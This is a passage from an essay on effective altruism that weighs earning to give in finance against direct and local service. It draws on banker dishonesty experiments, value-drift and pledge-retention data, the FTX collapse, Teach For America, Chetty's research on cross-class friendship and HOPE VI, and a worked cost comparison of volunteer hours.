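To settle this, researchers would have to follow people who cared about malaria before taking their first jobs. Some would go into finance and others into medicine, teaching or charity work, and after ten years the researchers would compare how much each group still did about malaria. If the traders had lapsed more often, the researchers would have to check whether the traders had been less committed from the start. If traders with altruistic friends had lapsed no more often than the doctors, 80,000 Hours would be right about the remedy. Existing research covers only parts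 of this comparison.

### Bankers and coin tosses

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on banking and honesty. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. About half were traders, private bankers, or asset or investment managers, and the rest worked in support units such as human resources. The researchers randomly chose 61 to answer seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for. The other 67 answered questions about things like how much television they watched.

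Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, alone, and reported the results online. They knew in advance which side would win about $20 on each toss, so an employee who reported ten wins could claim about $200. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who claimed at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but honest people should win about half the time.

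Those who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, which could be luck. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2 percent, or about 355 of 610 tosses, which is fifty more than honest reporting would produce on average. The researchers estimate that roughly a quarter of this group cheated. They found no significant effect when they ran the experiment with 133 people from other industries, or with 222 students who were asked about banks.

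Cohn and colleagues concluded that banking culture makes people less honest. They also found that the bankers who had been thinking about work agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, and that people who agreed with this tended to report more wins. They didn't find that thinking about work made bankers more competitive, or more likely to expect other bankers to cheat.

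The result supports Brooks less than it first seems to. He predicted that a person would gradually become someone else, but after more than a decade in banking, these employees were honest when they were thinking about television. They seem to have had one set of standards for work and another for the rest of life. A donor might therefore be much less generous if she decides what to give at her desk on bonus day, while her colleagues compare bonuses, than if she decides at home.

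Five years later, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East and found no significant effect in either group. In the Asia Pacific group, bankers who had been thinking about work reported about a tenth of a win more in ten tosses than the others, compared with two thirds of a win in the original study. Bankers in that group claimed slightly more wins than a fair coin should give, whether or not they had been thinking about work.

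The Middle Eastern result is weak evidence either way, because the questions about work may not have made people think about banking. The researchers checked this by asking everyone to complete word fragments. They expected a banker thinking about work to complete one fragment as "stock", but only 2 of the 71 who had answered the work questions did so, while 47 wrote "clock". Another fragment could become "broker", but many people wrote "cooker", the local word for a stove. The researchers point out that these were commercial bankers, who may not think much about stocks or brokers. They changed the words for the Asia Pacific study, where the questions did bring banking to mind.

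The larger problem is which banks agreed to take part. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Newspapers around the world had covered the first study, so a bank with something to hide had good reason to refuse. Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019) reports that Cohn and colleagues made this point in their reply and added that the bank they had studied had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices.

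Both results may be right for the banks they came from. In a 2014 summary on the University of Zurich's website, the Zurich team warned that its study couldn't show that banking in general has a dishonest culture, although 80 more employees from other banks had behaved much like the first 128. The main experiment had only 128 people, so its effect could also have been partly luck. A graduate with an offer from a bank would learn more from that bank's record in court than from either study. Neither team tested a firm like Trigg's, where programmers write trading software and may never meet a customer they could cheat.

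In a test more relevant to donors, Rahwan and colleagues told some of the Asia Pacific bankers that their winnings, up to about $140, would go to a charity linked to the bank. These bankers reported about as many wins as those playing for themselves, with no statistically clear difference. Playing for a good cause didn't noticeably make them more or less honest.

### Who goes into finance

Michel Maréchal, one of the Zurich researchers, told Scientific American (*Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*) that the key question was whether banks corrupt the people who work for them or attract people who were already less honest. His experiment avoided this question by comparing bankers with other bankers. Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020) studied it directly in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* by testing people before they had careers.

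In 2013, researchers invited 265 business and economics students at Goethe University in Frankfurt to play a game with real money. One player gets 8 euros and can send any whole number of them to a partner. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. A trustworthy partner returns a good share, though she doesn't have to. More than six years later, the researchers reached 86 percent of the students again and asked what jobs they had taken.

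Students whose first permanent job was in finance had returned about 30 percent less money, on average, than those who went elsewhere. Among the third who had been keenest on finance in 2013, those who got finance jobs had returned 50 percent less than those who took other work. So employers weren't screening out the less trustworthy applicants, and may even have been choosing them. The link between wanting to work in finance and returning less also held among students who had never worked in the industry, so the industry's culture can't have caused it. The published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2022), reports that students eager to work in finance were also less willing to cooperate.

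The study compared people's trustworthiness in 2013 with the jobs they took later, so it can't show whether those jobs changed them. Bankers might start out less trustworthy and become even less so on the job. But if bankers seem selfish, some of that selfishness probably predates their work in banking.

Someone earning to give goes into finance for an unusual reason, so the averages for her classmates may not apply to her. But she will work beside those classmates, and Brooks thinks people become like those around them. 80,000 Hours was surely right that finance contains plenty of altruistic people, but judging by the Frankfurt figures, she would have to look harder for them there than in most other industries.

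### How many keep giving

Effective altruists use the term "value drift" for the gradual loss of the commitments people started with. Savoie (2018) made an early attempt to measure it in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, counting people he had met during his first year in the movement. All of them had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by taking a giving pledge or running a local group. He sorted them into "50 percent" and "10 percent" people, rough labels for how much of their lives they devoted to effective altruism. Someone who worked long hours for a charity could be a 50 percent person without donating half their income.

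Five years later, 9 of the 16 people in the 50 percent group were still at that level, as were 8 of the 22 in the 10 percent group. The other 21 had drifted, though this includes anyone who had cut back from 50 to 10 percent and was still doing a good deal. Savoie gives the drift rates as about 30 and 60 percent, but his counts work out to 44 and 64 percent. Most of those he talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

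Savoie's sample of 38 acquaintances can't show what happens to effective altruists in general. He counted only people he had kept up with, and he suspects he drifts apart from those who leave, which would make his figures too low. Some of his readers thought the figures might mislead in other ways. One had recently had a baby and found that effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about her impact, though nobody asked the baby's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She pointed out that the assumption could be self-fulfilling, because people stop telling a woman about jobs and projects if they think she has lost interest.

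Savoie found no single cause, but many people had drifted after leaving university, changing jobs, moving to another city, marrying or having children. To avoid exposing anyone, he combined several real cases into a fictional student called Alice. Alice runs a university group and takes a pledge, then has a hard year and falls in love with a man who doesn't share her interest in charity. She goes into consulting and tells herself that she is building up experience, though she knows that his family's preference for a normal job is a large part of the reason.

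Alice's story partly fits Brooks's prediction, since she takes a job outside her cause and loses her commitment to it. One of Savoie's readers described the process as Brooks does, saying that people usually change what they do first and then change their values to match. But Alice's affection for someone close to her helps draw her away from distant strangers, and Brooks also feared the opposite, that concern for distant people would weaken love for those close by. None of the studies of bankers or donors described here tested that, because none asked whether people had grown less close to their families and friends.

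Giving What We Can has far more data, because its members can record their donations on its website. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, looked at people who took the 10 percent pledge between 2013 and 2023 and worked out what share recorded any donation in each year afterwards. A simple formula fits the figures closely:

**share recording after *t* years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ**

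In the first year, when *t* is zero, the two parts add up to 59.4 percent. The second part then shrinks by nearly half every year, so the share settles at about 28 percent.

| Years since taking the pledge | Share recording a donation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 28% |

Members don't have to record what they give, so some of the missing 70 percent may still be keeping their promise. Whitfield surveyed members who weren't recording and found no meaningful sign that most of them were donating. He estimates that members give only about 14 percent more in total than they record. The records also overcount some giving, because some people set up a monthly donation on the website and later cancelled it at the bank, but the website went on counting it.

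Members who keep recording their donations give about as much as before, roughly $8,500 a year. Giving What We Can had believed that average donations held steady or rose over time because those who stayed made up for those who left. Whitfield's analysis found the opposite. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* then found that members leave even faster than Whitfield had estimated, but that those who stay give more as the years pass. It also found that people who try a smaller or shorter pledge first are much more likely to keep the full one. That may be partly because those who dislike giving find this out during the trial and don't take the full pledge.

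These figures make Trigg's plan look less impressive. On Whitfield's formula, the average member records a little over ten years' worth of donations in a thirty-five-year working life. Someone who gave $50,000 every year for thirty-five years would save about 318 people at GiveWell's cost per life saved with bed nets. If he drifted like the average member, he could expect to save about 95, which is still a great many. Trigg had already started giving half his pay when Matthews met him, so he would probably do better than someone who had only signed a form.

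The figures support Brooks's fear that commitments fade, but not his explanation, because Giving What We Can's members do all sorts of work and Whitfield's formula lumps them together. If members who teach or nurse lapse as often as those who trade, finance has little to do with it. The figures also can't properly test 80,000 Hours' remedies. Everyone who took the pledge had made a promise of some kind, and most had stopped recording donations within two years, so a promise alone doesn't seem to keep people committed for long. Friends may help more. One of the students and volunteers who helped to start the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011 told Savoie's readers that making a few very altruistic friends had made a huge difference to what he or she did. Another reader judged that about three quarters of those seventeen founders were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. But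 founders are hardly typical of the people who join a movement.

Value drift also gives direct work an advantage that the usual comparison of careers leaves out. A nurse who has stopped caring about malaria may still vaccinate children, because the clinic pays her to do it. A trader who has stopped caring can keep working without helping any child, because the good she does by earning to give depends on her choosing to donate, year after year, against her own interest.

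Savoie therefore suggests having the employer send a fixed part of each month's pay to charity before it reaches the donor's account. People who haven't yet chosen a charity can put the money into a donor-advised fund, which can pay out only to charities, so they can't later spend it on a bigger house. He is also wary of spending years on a prestigious career with a plan to do good afterwards. MacAskill's suggestion that unsure graduates try a well-paid job first carries a little of the same risk. Savoie worries that fewer of them will still want a charity job afterwards, even if they could easily get one.

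### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm to earn money to give away, and later became by far the richest person ever to earn to give. In November 2023, a year after his exchange FTX collapsed, a New York jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Many people took his fall as proof that Brooks had been right.

Outsiders can't tell which of Brooks's fears he would confirm. He may have lost interest in doing good as he grew rich and kept talking about it because it was useful. In that case, he came to care more about the hedge fund and less about malaria. Or he may have stayed committed and thought that doing so much good justified gambling with other people's savings. Brooks's mechanism wouldn't explain that, because his commitment would have lasted and led him to cause the damage.

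Bankman-Fried's case counts against 80,000 Hours' list of precautions. He had publicly promised to give away nearly everything he earned, and several of his closest colleagues were effective altruists. Public promises and altruistic colleagues are good ways to stop people from losing interest in charity, but they are much less useful against someone who breaks the law while his friends admire his generosity. They might even help him by making customers trust him.

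FTX's collapse also shows that calculations of expected impact have to include rare disasters. Giving What We Can's roughly 20,000 donors and members together record a little over $80 million in donations a year, so each billion dollars that went missing from FTX equaled about twelve years of their recorded giving. The lawyers who wound up the company eventually recovered much of the money, but customers who couldn't get at their savings for two years were still badly hurt. Someone who pursues a very large fortune because a small chance of billions raises the average should also count the small chance of doing this much harm.

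Sam Bankman-Fried's case can't show how often earning to give ends in fraud. Thousands of people have given steadily from ordinary salaries without press attention, and many financiers with no interest in effective altruism have committed fraud. A developer who gives away a tenth of her pay can learn little about her own character from FTX, except perhaps that other people's praise for her donations is poor evidence of it.

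### What service does to those who serve

If daily work shapes people, then working among those in need should shape them too, presumably for the better. Brooks suggests this when he advises someone who cares about dying children to go where the children are. This effect is hard to test because people who choose such work are probably more sympathetic to begin with.

Teach For America makes a good test possible. It recruits graduates from leading American universities to teach for two years in schools in poor areas, and turns most applicants away. Suppose it scored applicants out of 100 and admitted those with 70 or more. An applicant with 71 would be very similar to one with 69, but only the first would go on to teach. If a large group just above the line later thinks differently from a large group just below it, the teaching is probably the reason.

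In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn (2018) surveyed more than 32,000 Teach for America applicants and compared those who had just made the cut with those who had just missed it. Those who served came to see the American economy and society more as poorer people do. Conn explains in Vanderbilt University's *Teach for America service leads to empathy* (2017) that they were more likely to recognise outside barriers that hold disadvantaged people back. Grossmann reports in *How TV and service projects impact what Americans believe about inequality* that those who had just made the cut also showed less racial resentment.

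Dobbie and Fryer (2015) found something similar in an earlier survey that used the same method. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, they report that serving made people more racially tolerant, more hopeful about poor children's prospects, and more likely to work in education afterwards. The two results are compatible, because a teacher can believe both that her pupils are capable of a great deal and that much of what stands in their way is not their fault.

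This is much better evidence than anyone has offered about donors, but it has gaps. The online appendix to *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* lists 120,417 finalists, so only about a quarter of them answered the survey. If teachers whose views had changed were more likely to reply than those who had hated the job, the effect would look larger than it was. The surveys also asked mostly about beliefs, though Vanderbilt called the result empathy in its headline. A teacher can learn why her pupils are poor without becoming warmer or better at accepting help, the qualities Brooks wanted to protect.

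The results are also weak evidence that an hour at a soup kitchen changes a volunteer. These teachers spent all day with the same children for two years and were responsible for whether they learned to read. Someone who serves soup on Saturdays may learn very little about the people in the queue. The results don't particularly favour staying close to home either, since many of the teachers had moved to places where they knew nobody. Long contact with people unlike themselves seems to have changed them, and a nurse from Boston could have that kind of contact in Congo.

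The finding that teachers go on to work in education gives an effective altruist reasons both for and against direct service. It suggests that direct service can strengthen a commitment that might fade in a job taken only for the salary. But service seems to attach people to the need they have seen, even if they could do more good elsewhere. By Brooks's own reasoning, a graduate who cares most about malaria and spends two years teaching in Detroit should expect to end up caring more about Detroit and less about malaria.

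## What local service and local ties achieve

If the graduate who taught in Detroit stays there, she can count the pupils who learn to read. She may also befriend their families, write a reference for somebody's older brother, and go to meetings about the park, but the good this does is hard to include in a career calculation. Until recently, researchers had no large-scale data on what such ties do for people.

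### Friends across class lines

In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) used data on 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, about 84 percent of Americans that age. They ranked users by signs of income and education, split them into a richer half and a poorer half, and looked at who was friends with whom. On average, 38.8 percent of a poorer person's friends came from the richer half, compared with 70.6 percent of a richer person's friends.

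Richer people make up 49 percent of the poorer half's friends in Minneapolis and 32 percent in Indianapolis. Children from poor families who grew up in Minneapolis had household incomes of about $34,300 at age 35, compared with about $24,700 for those who grew up in Indianapolis. Across all counties, the correlation between cross-class friendship and poor children's later income is 0.65, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

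*Are Connections the Way to Get Ahead?* (Peterson, Dills and Shakeel, 2024) reports a much weaker correlation for volunteering in the same research, 0.18. Squaring the correlations shows that cross-class friendship statistically accounts for about 42 percent of the variation between counties and volunteering for about 3 percent.

This finding weakens the case for volunteering as a way to give poor children a better start, but the measure is crude. Chetty and colleagues counted anyone in a Facebook group for volunteering or activism, such as Adopt a Senior, as a volunteer. Children's incomes also don't measure the benefits of volunteering to other people. An old man may be much better off for getting a lift to the hospital every Thursday. Chetty and colleagues also warn that cross-class friendship may not be the best measure of a community for other purposes. Tight-knit friendships, in which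 a person's friends know one another, predict how long poor people live better than cross-class friendships do.

Cross-class friendship might be a result of children's success rather than a cause of it. If many poor children in a county grow up to be well paid and keep their old friends, the county will have plenty of friendships between rich and poor. Chetty and colleagues therefore looked at friendships from high school, before anyone had a career, and still found a correlation of 0.44. They also drew on research that compared children whose families moved to a county when they were young with children who arrived later. They estimate that poor children would earn about 20 percent more as adults if they grew up in counties with as much cross-class friendship as the average better-off child has. So such counties are good for poor children, but the reason may be something other than the friendships,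 such as better schools.

Peterson and colleagues think high school friendships across class lines matter less than family structure. When they added family structure, test scores and differences between states to the comparison, marriage and two-parent households had the largest weight, at 0.44. Test scores had 0.19 and the friendships 0.11. Community life, which includes congregations, civic groups and volunteering, had only 0.07, though the published version, *Social Capital, Families, Friendships, and Inter-generational Mobility* (2025), ranks it second to family. *New research confirms importance of social capital and two parent families*, from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, reports a similar gap between family and community. Poor children's later income had a correlation of 0.71 with family unity and 0.18 with community health.

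The best evidence that contact itself matters comes from housing. Between 1993 and 2010, the federal HOPE VI programme spent $17 billion demolishing 262 run-down public housing projects and replacing them with a mix of subsidised and market-rate homes. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared the rebuilt projects with similar ones that were not rebuilt. Children who moved into the new public housing earned 16 percent more as adults and were 17 percent more likely to go to college, and the boys were 20 percent less likely to end up in prison. To check that these gains didn't just reflect more promising families moving in, the researchers compared siblings who had lived there for different numbers of years, and found similar results. Each extra year raised a child's later household income by about 2.8 percent.

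The gains depended on who lived nearby. Children gained most where peers of the same age, sex and race within a mile of the project came from better-off families. Where those peers were poorest, children gained nothing, despite having the same new homes. Opportunity Insights (2026), the Harvard research group behind the study, reports that well-off people made up 49 percent of public housing residents' friends at the rebuilt sites and 37 percent at other sites.

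Localists can claim some of this benefit, but only for ties between people of different classes. A cleaner's son may gain a lot from playing on the same football team as a doctor's daughter. A wealthy parent who raises money for her own children's school may spend just as much time on it, but she mostly strengthens ties among people who are already doing well.

The setting also affects whether poorer people befriend richer ones. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, found that poorer people were about 20 percent more likely to befriend a given richer person in their congregation than one in their neighbourhood. The same churchgoers were less likely to make such friends anywhere else, so the difference isn't just due to churchgoers being friendlier. Jeremy Beer, who wants donors to support local churches, could fairly cite this finding. But rich and poor people mostly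 worship in different places, so they seldom have the chance to form these friendships.

An effective altruist would still ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere. HOPE VI cost $168,200 in public money per home, enough to save about thirty lives at GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 each. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the children who live in one rebuilt home over its first ten years will earn $218,800 more in their lifetimes, and that the government will get much of its money back in tax. Their estimate leaves out what families lost when the demolitions scattered their old neighbours. HOPE VI still looks like an excellent use of an American housing budget, but few donors who counted everyone equally would choose it over saving thirty children's lives.

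### Neighbourhood groups and crime

Tocqueville admired local associations mainly for what they taught their members, but such associations may also make a neighbourhood safer. In *Community and the Crime Decline*, Sharkey, Torrats-Espinosa and Takyar (2017) followed 264 American cities for more than twenty years, during which the national murder rate fell by about half. They counted nonprofits that fought crime or tried to build stronger communities. In South Central Los Angeles, for example, activists hired former prisoners to clean the streets and organised 57 block groups to keep drug dealers out of the alleys.

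People start community groups to fight crime where crime is bad, so a simple comparison would make the groups look harmful. To avoid this problem, Sharkey and colleagues looked at charities for the arts, medical research and the environment. When a city has plenty of grant money, nonprofits of every kind multiply, including those that fight crime, whether or not crime has changed. If the arts, medical and environmental charities don't affect crime themselves, any fall in crime that follows this growth should come from the community groups. On that assumption, ten more community groups in a city of 100,000 people cut murders by 9 percent and violent crime by 6 percent.

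The assumption is open to doubt, because a city with plenty of grants may also have plenty of jobs, and a youth orchestra may keep teenagers out of trouble. But some local work has passed a stricter test. Sharkey and colleagues cite a Philadelphia project in which the Pennsylvania Horticultural Society cleared rubbish from randomly chosen vacant lots and planted grass and trees, after which gun assaults fell. They suspect that community groups work partly by building trust between neighbours, but they measured crime rather than trust.

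Even if their estimate is correct, it doesn't show that local groups are a cheap way to save lives. Suppose a city of 100,000 has ten murders a year. Ten more groups would prevent 0.9 murders a year. If each group spends $100,000 a year, each life saved costs about $1.1 million. To prevent deaths as cheaply as bed nets do, each group would have to run on about $500 a year. A small volunteer group with little equipment might manage that. This calculation also leaves out the robberies and beatings the groups prevent.

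### What people on the spot can see

A localist could answer that calculations like these are only as reliable as the reports behind them. Schambra makes this point using Nina Munk's account of Jeffrey Sachs's Millennium Villages, which tried to improve farming, health and schooling all at once. He argues that Munk could see things the data didn't show because she had earned the villagers' trust. By Schambra's account, Sachs brought greetings from the UN Secretary General and stayed for a few stage-managed hours.

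People tell powerful visitors what they want to hear, and those who depend on a grant have good reason to send good news. Foreign funding can also change what local people do. The political theorist Rubenstein (2016), in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, cites Indian organisations that tried to please foreign funders by working directly against violence towards women, but neglected its underlying cause, women's lack of jobs. She complains that effective altruists rarely discuss such issues with poor people or with the activists who work alongside them.

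Effective altruists can agree that the evidence from the Millennium Villages was poor. Sachs's team didn't choose the villages at random, so even accurate figures couldn't have shown what would have happened without the project. In a randomised trial of bed nets, researchers draw lots to decide which villages get nets first, then count the deaths in both groups. That count doesn't depend on what a charity's head office hopes to find. After a distribution, surveyors, who are also near the problem, can visit a sample of homes to see whether the nets are hanging over the beds.

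Seeing a neighbourhood first-hand can also mislead people. Household incomes in rebuilt HOPE VI neighbourhoods rose by 45 percent compared with similar places because richer people moved in, so adults there would have looked much better off to anyone walking through. Chetty and colleagues followed the original residents through their tax records and found that the adults among them earned no more than they would have otherwise. A neighbour who knew everyone on the street could easily have missed this, because the original residents had scattered.

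Munk's example is strongest against plans to remake a whole village, since their success depends on markets, officials and habits that outsiders may not understand. It is weaker against bed nets or vitamin pills, which donors can test individually and which have much the same effect from village to village. It is weaker still against cash, because the families who receive it use their own knowledge to spend it. Trials can miss slow or diffuse political effects, as Rubenstein and Mouser both point out, and someone who lives nearby may notice these effects years before a researcher does.

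The objection applies more strongly to people who work on policy than to people who buy nets, because policy workers often have no trial to rely on. Rubenstein cites an American law that makes companies show that minerals from Congo aren't funding the fighting there. Activists from both countries have argued that the law did little to stop the conflict and made life much worse for miners and their families. A graduate who goes to Washington to help the poor abroad has more reason than Trigg had to worry about doing such harm.

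Local knowledge is most useful to a donor like Carol Sue Snowden, whose story Rubenstein also tells. Snowden worked for thirty years as a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, lived frugally, and left over $1 million to the library and seven local schools. She presumably knew better than any foundation what they needed. But she could know that without knowing whether her money would do more good elsewhere, and the same amount spent on bed nets would have saved about 180 lives.

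### If everyone left

If the ablest and most generous young people in a town all took the advice to go where they could do the most good, fewer people would be left to coach the football team, sit on the school board and befriend children from poorer families. Chetty's research makes this worry more serious, because it suggests that poor children gain from contact with better-off people. If 30 of every 100 adults in a neighbourhood are well off and ten of those 30 leave, the well-off share falls to about 22 percent.

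Effective altruists can reply that they are advising one more person, not making a rule for everybody. Everyone would starve if everyone became a dentist, but that's no reason for one person to avoid dentistry. The advice should also change as people leave, because a coach who remains becomes harder to replace and so has more reason to stay. The movement is also small. Giving What We Can has about 11,000 pledgers worldwide, while around two million Americans finish a bachelor's degree every year, so nearly all the graduates who leave their towns do so out of ordinary ambition.

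This reply is much weaker when a project depends on a few people. Suppose a youth club has twelve volunteers and needs eight. Four can leave, but if a fifth leaves, the club closes. If five of them read the same career guide and each leaves because she assumes the club will manage without her, it will close. Each should allow for the chance that her departure will be the one that closes it. If she puts that chance at one in five, she should count a fifth of the club's value against leaving.

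The reply also fails if people can't respond to the gaps that others leave. A woman who moved away at 22 and has a mortgage and children in another city by 45 probably won't move back because the youth club has closed. A movement that is tiny nationally can also be large in one place. If it recruited most of the public-spirited students at the only university in a poor region, its advisers would have to consider how losing all of them would affect the region, rather than assess each departure separately.

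### Hedging and local debts

Some people defend local giving by arguing that nobody can really calculate what a gift achieves. A children's theatre in Chicago probably won't save a life directly, but it might inspire a girl who becomes a great president and saves millions. On this view, donors should divide their money as investors do, putting some into bed nets, which resemble bonds, and some into the arts, which are more like a start-up.

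Investors spread their money mainly because a large loss would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. Saving lives is different, because the hundredth child's life matters as much as the first. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore give to the charity she expects to save the most. She has reason to spread her money if that charity runs short of good uses for it, or if she wants to learn which charities work. The chance that a theatre will inspire a future president also doesn't do much to justify funding it, since a child who survives malaria might become a great president too, and the theatre might inspire a disastrous one.

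There is a better case for owing something to one's own town. If a man dropped a coffee cup in the street and refused to pick it up because he was on his way to another city where he could collect far more litter per hour, most people would still tell him to pick it up. Anyone who lives in a place adds to its traffic, uses its parks and relies on neighbours, so it's reasonable to expect something back. But this debt is limited. Taxes and one Saturday of volunteering a month might cover it, which would leave most of a person's giving free to go elsewhere.

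People also resist the idea that donations can make up for harm. Hardly anyone would kill a stranger for $100 million, though the money could save about 18,000 lives. This reluctance supports 80,000 Hours' current advice against taking a harmful job to donate. It is no reason to turn down a well-paid job that is harmless. But someone who prefers a lower-paid job, and so has less to give, hasn't harmed anyone either.

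### Two hundred hours a year

Suppose a woman with a full-time job has 200 free hours a year, about four a week. She could tutor four local children for 50 hours each. She could do freelance work and donate the pay, as the lawyer at the soup kitchen might. Or she could offer a charity her professional skills for nothing. Leaving aside what each would do for her, the comparison needs several assumptions:

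- **Paid work.** She takes home $30 an hour and gives all $6,000 to buy bed nets, at $5,500 per life saved. Each child she saves lives another 60 healthy years.
- **Skilled volunteering.** A charity would otherwise pay $75 an hour for her work, but she spends half her time learning how the place runs, so she saves it $7,500. If it's a local charity, it does a tenth as much good per dollar as bed nets.
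- **Tutoring.** Each child gains as much from a year with her as children gained from a year in a rebuilt HOPE VI project, about 2.8 percent more income. Over a forty-year career, that adds up to 1.1 years' income, and a year's income counts the same as a healthy year of life. Nobody else would have tutored them.

The tutoring figures are generous because HOPE VI changed where children lived and whom they met, a much bigger change than an hour a week with a tutor. Most people would also give up more than a year's pay for an extra year of life.

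| How she spends the 200 hours | Calculation | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled work for a charity as effective as bed nets | $7,500 ÷ $5,500 × 60 | 82 |
| Paid work, with the pay donated | $6,000 ÷ $5,500 × 60 | 65 |
| Skilled work for a local charity | a tenth of 82 | 8 |
| Tutoring four local children | 4 × 1.1 | 4.4 |

Each year, tutoring falls about 61 healthy years short of paid work. To make up the difference, the tutor's relationship with each of her four pupils would have to be worth about 15 healthy years annually, on top of the lessons. Together, that is like saving one pupil's life every year. For tutoring to beat skilled work for the local charity, each relationship would need to be worth just under one healthy year, which is plausible for a boy who has no other adult to talk to. If she gave extra weight to people in her own town instead of putting a value on friendship,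 she would have to count a neighbour's good about fifteen times as much as a stranger's for tutoring to beat paid work.

The order also changes if nobody will pay her for the extra hours, because she then has nothing to donate. Paid work comes out ahead if she donates more than about $2 for every hour she works or, at $30 an hour, if she donates her pay more than one time in fifteen. Skilled volunteering for an excellent charity beats paid work only if it saves the charity more than $30 an hour. It saves nothing if the charity would have found another volunteer or didn't much need the work.

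Critics who refuse to put a number on friendship will reject the table, but they still have to choose how to spend their evenings. They can fairly add that a tutor who starts with four children in September shouldn't drop them in November to do work for a client.

If she already gives away a tenth of her $60,000 salary, she donates $6,000, as much as she would have earned by freelancing. A moderate would then say she can spend all 200 hours with her pupils.
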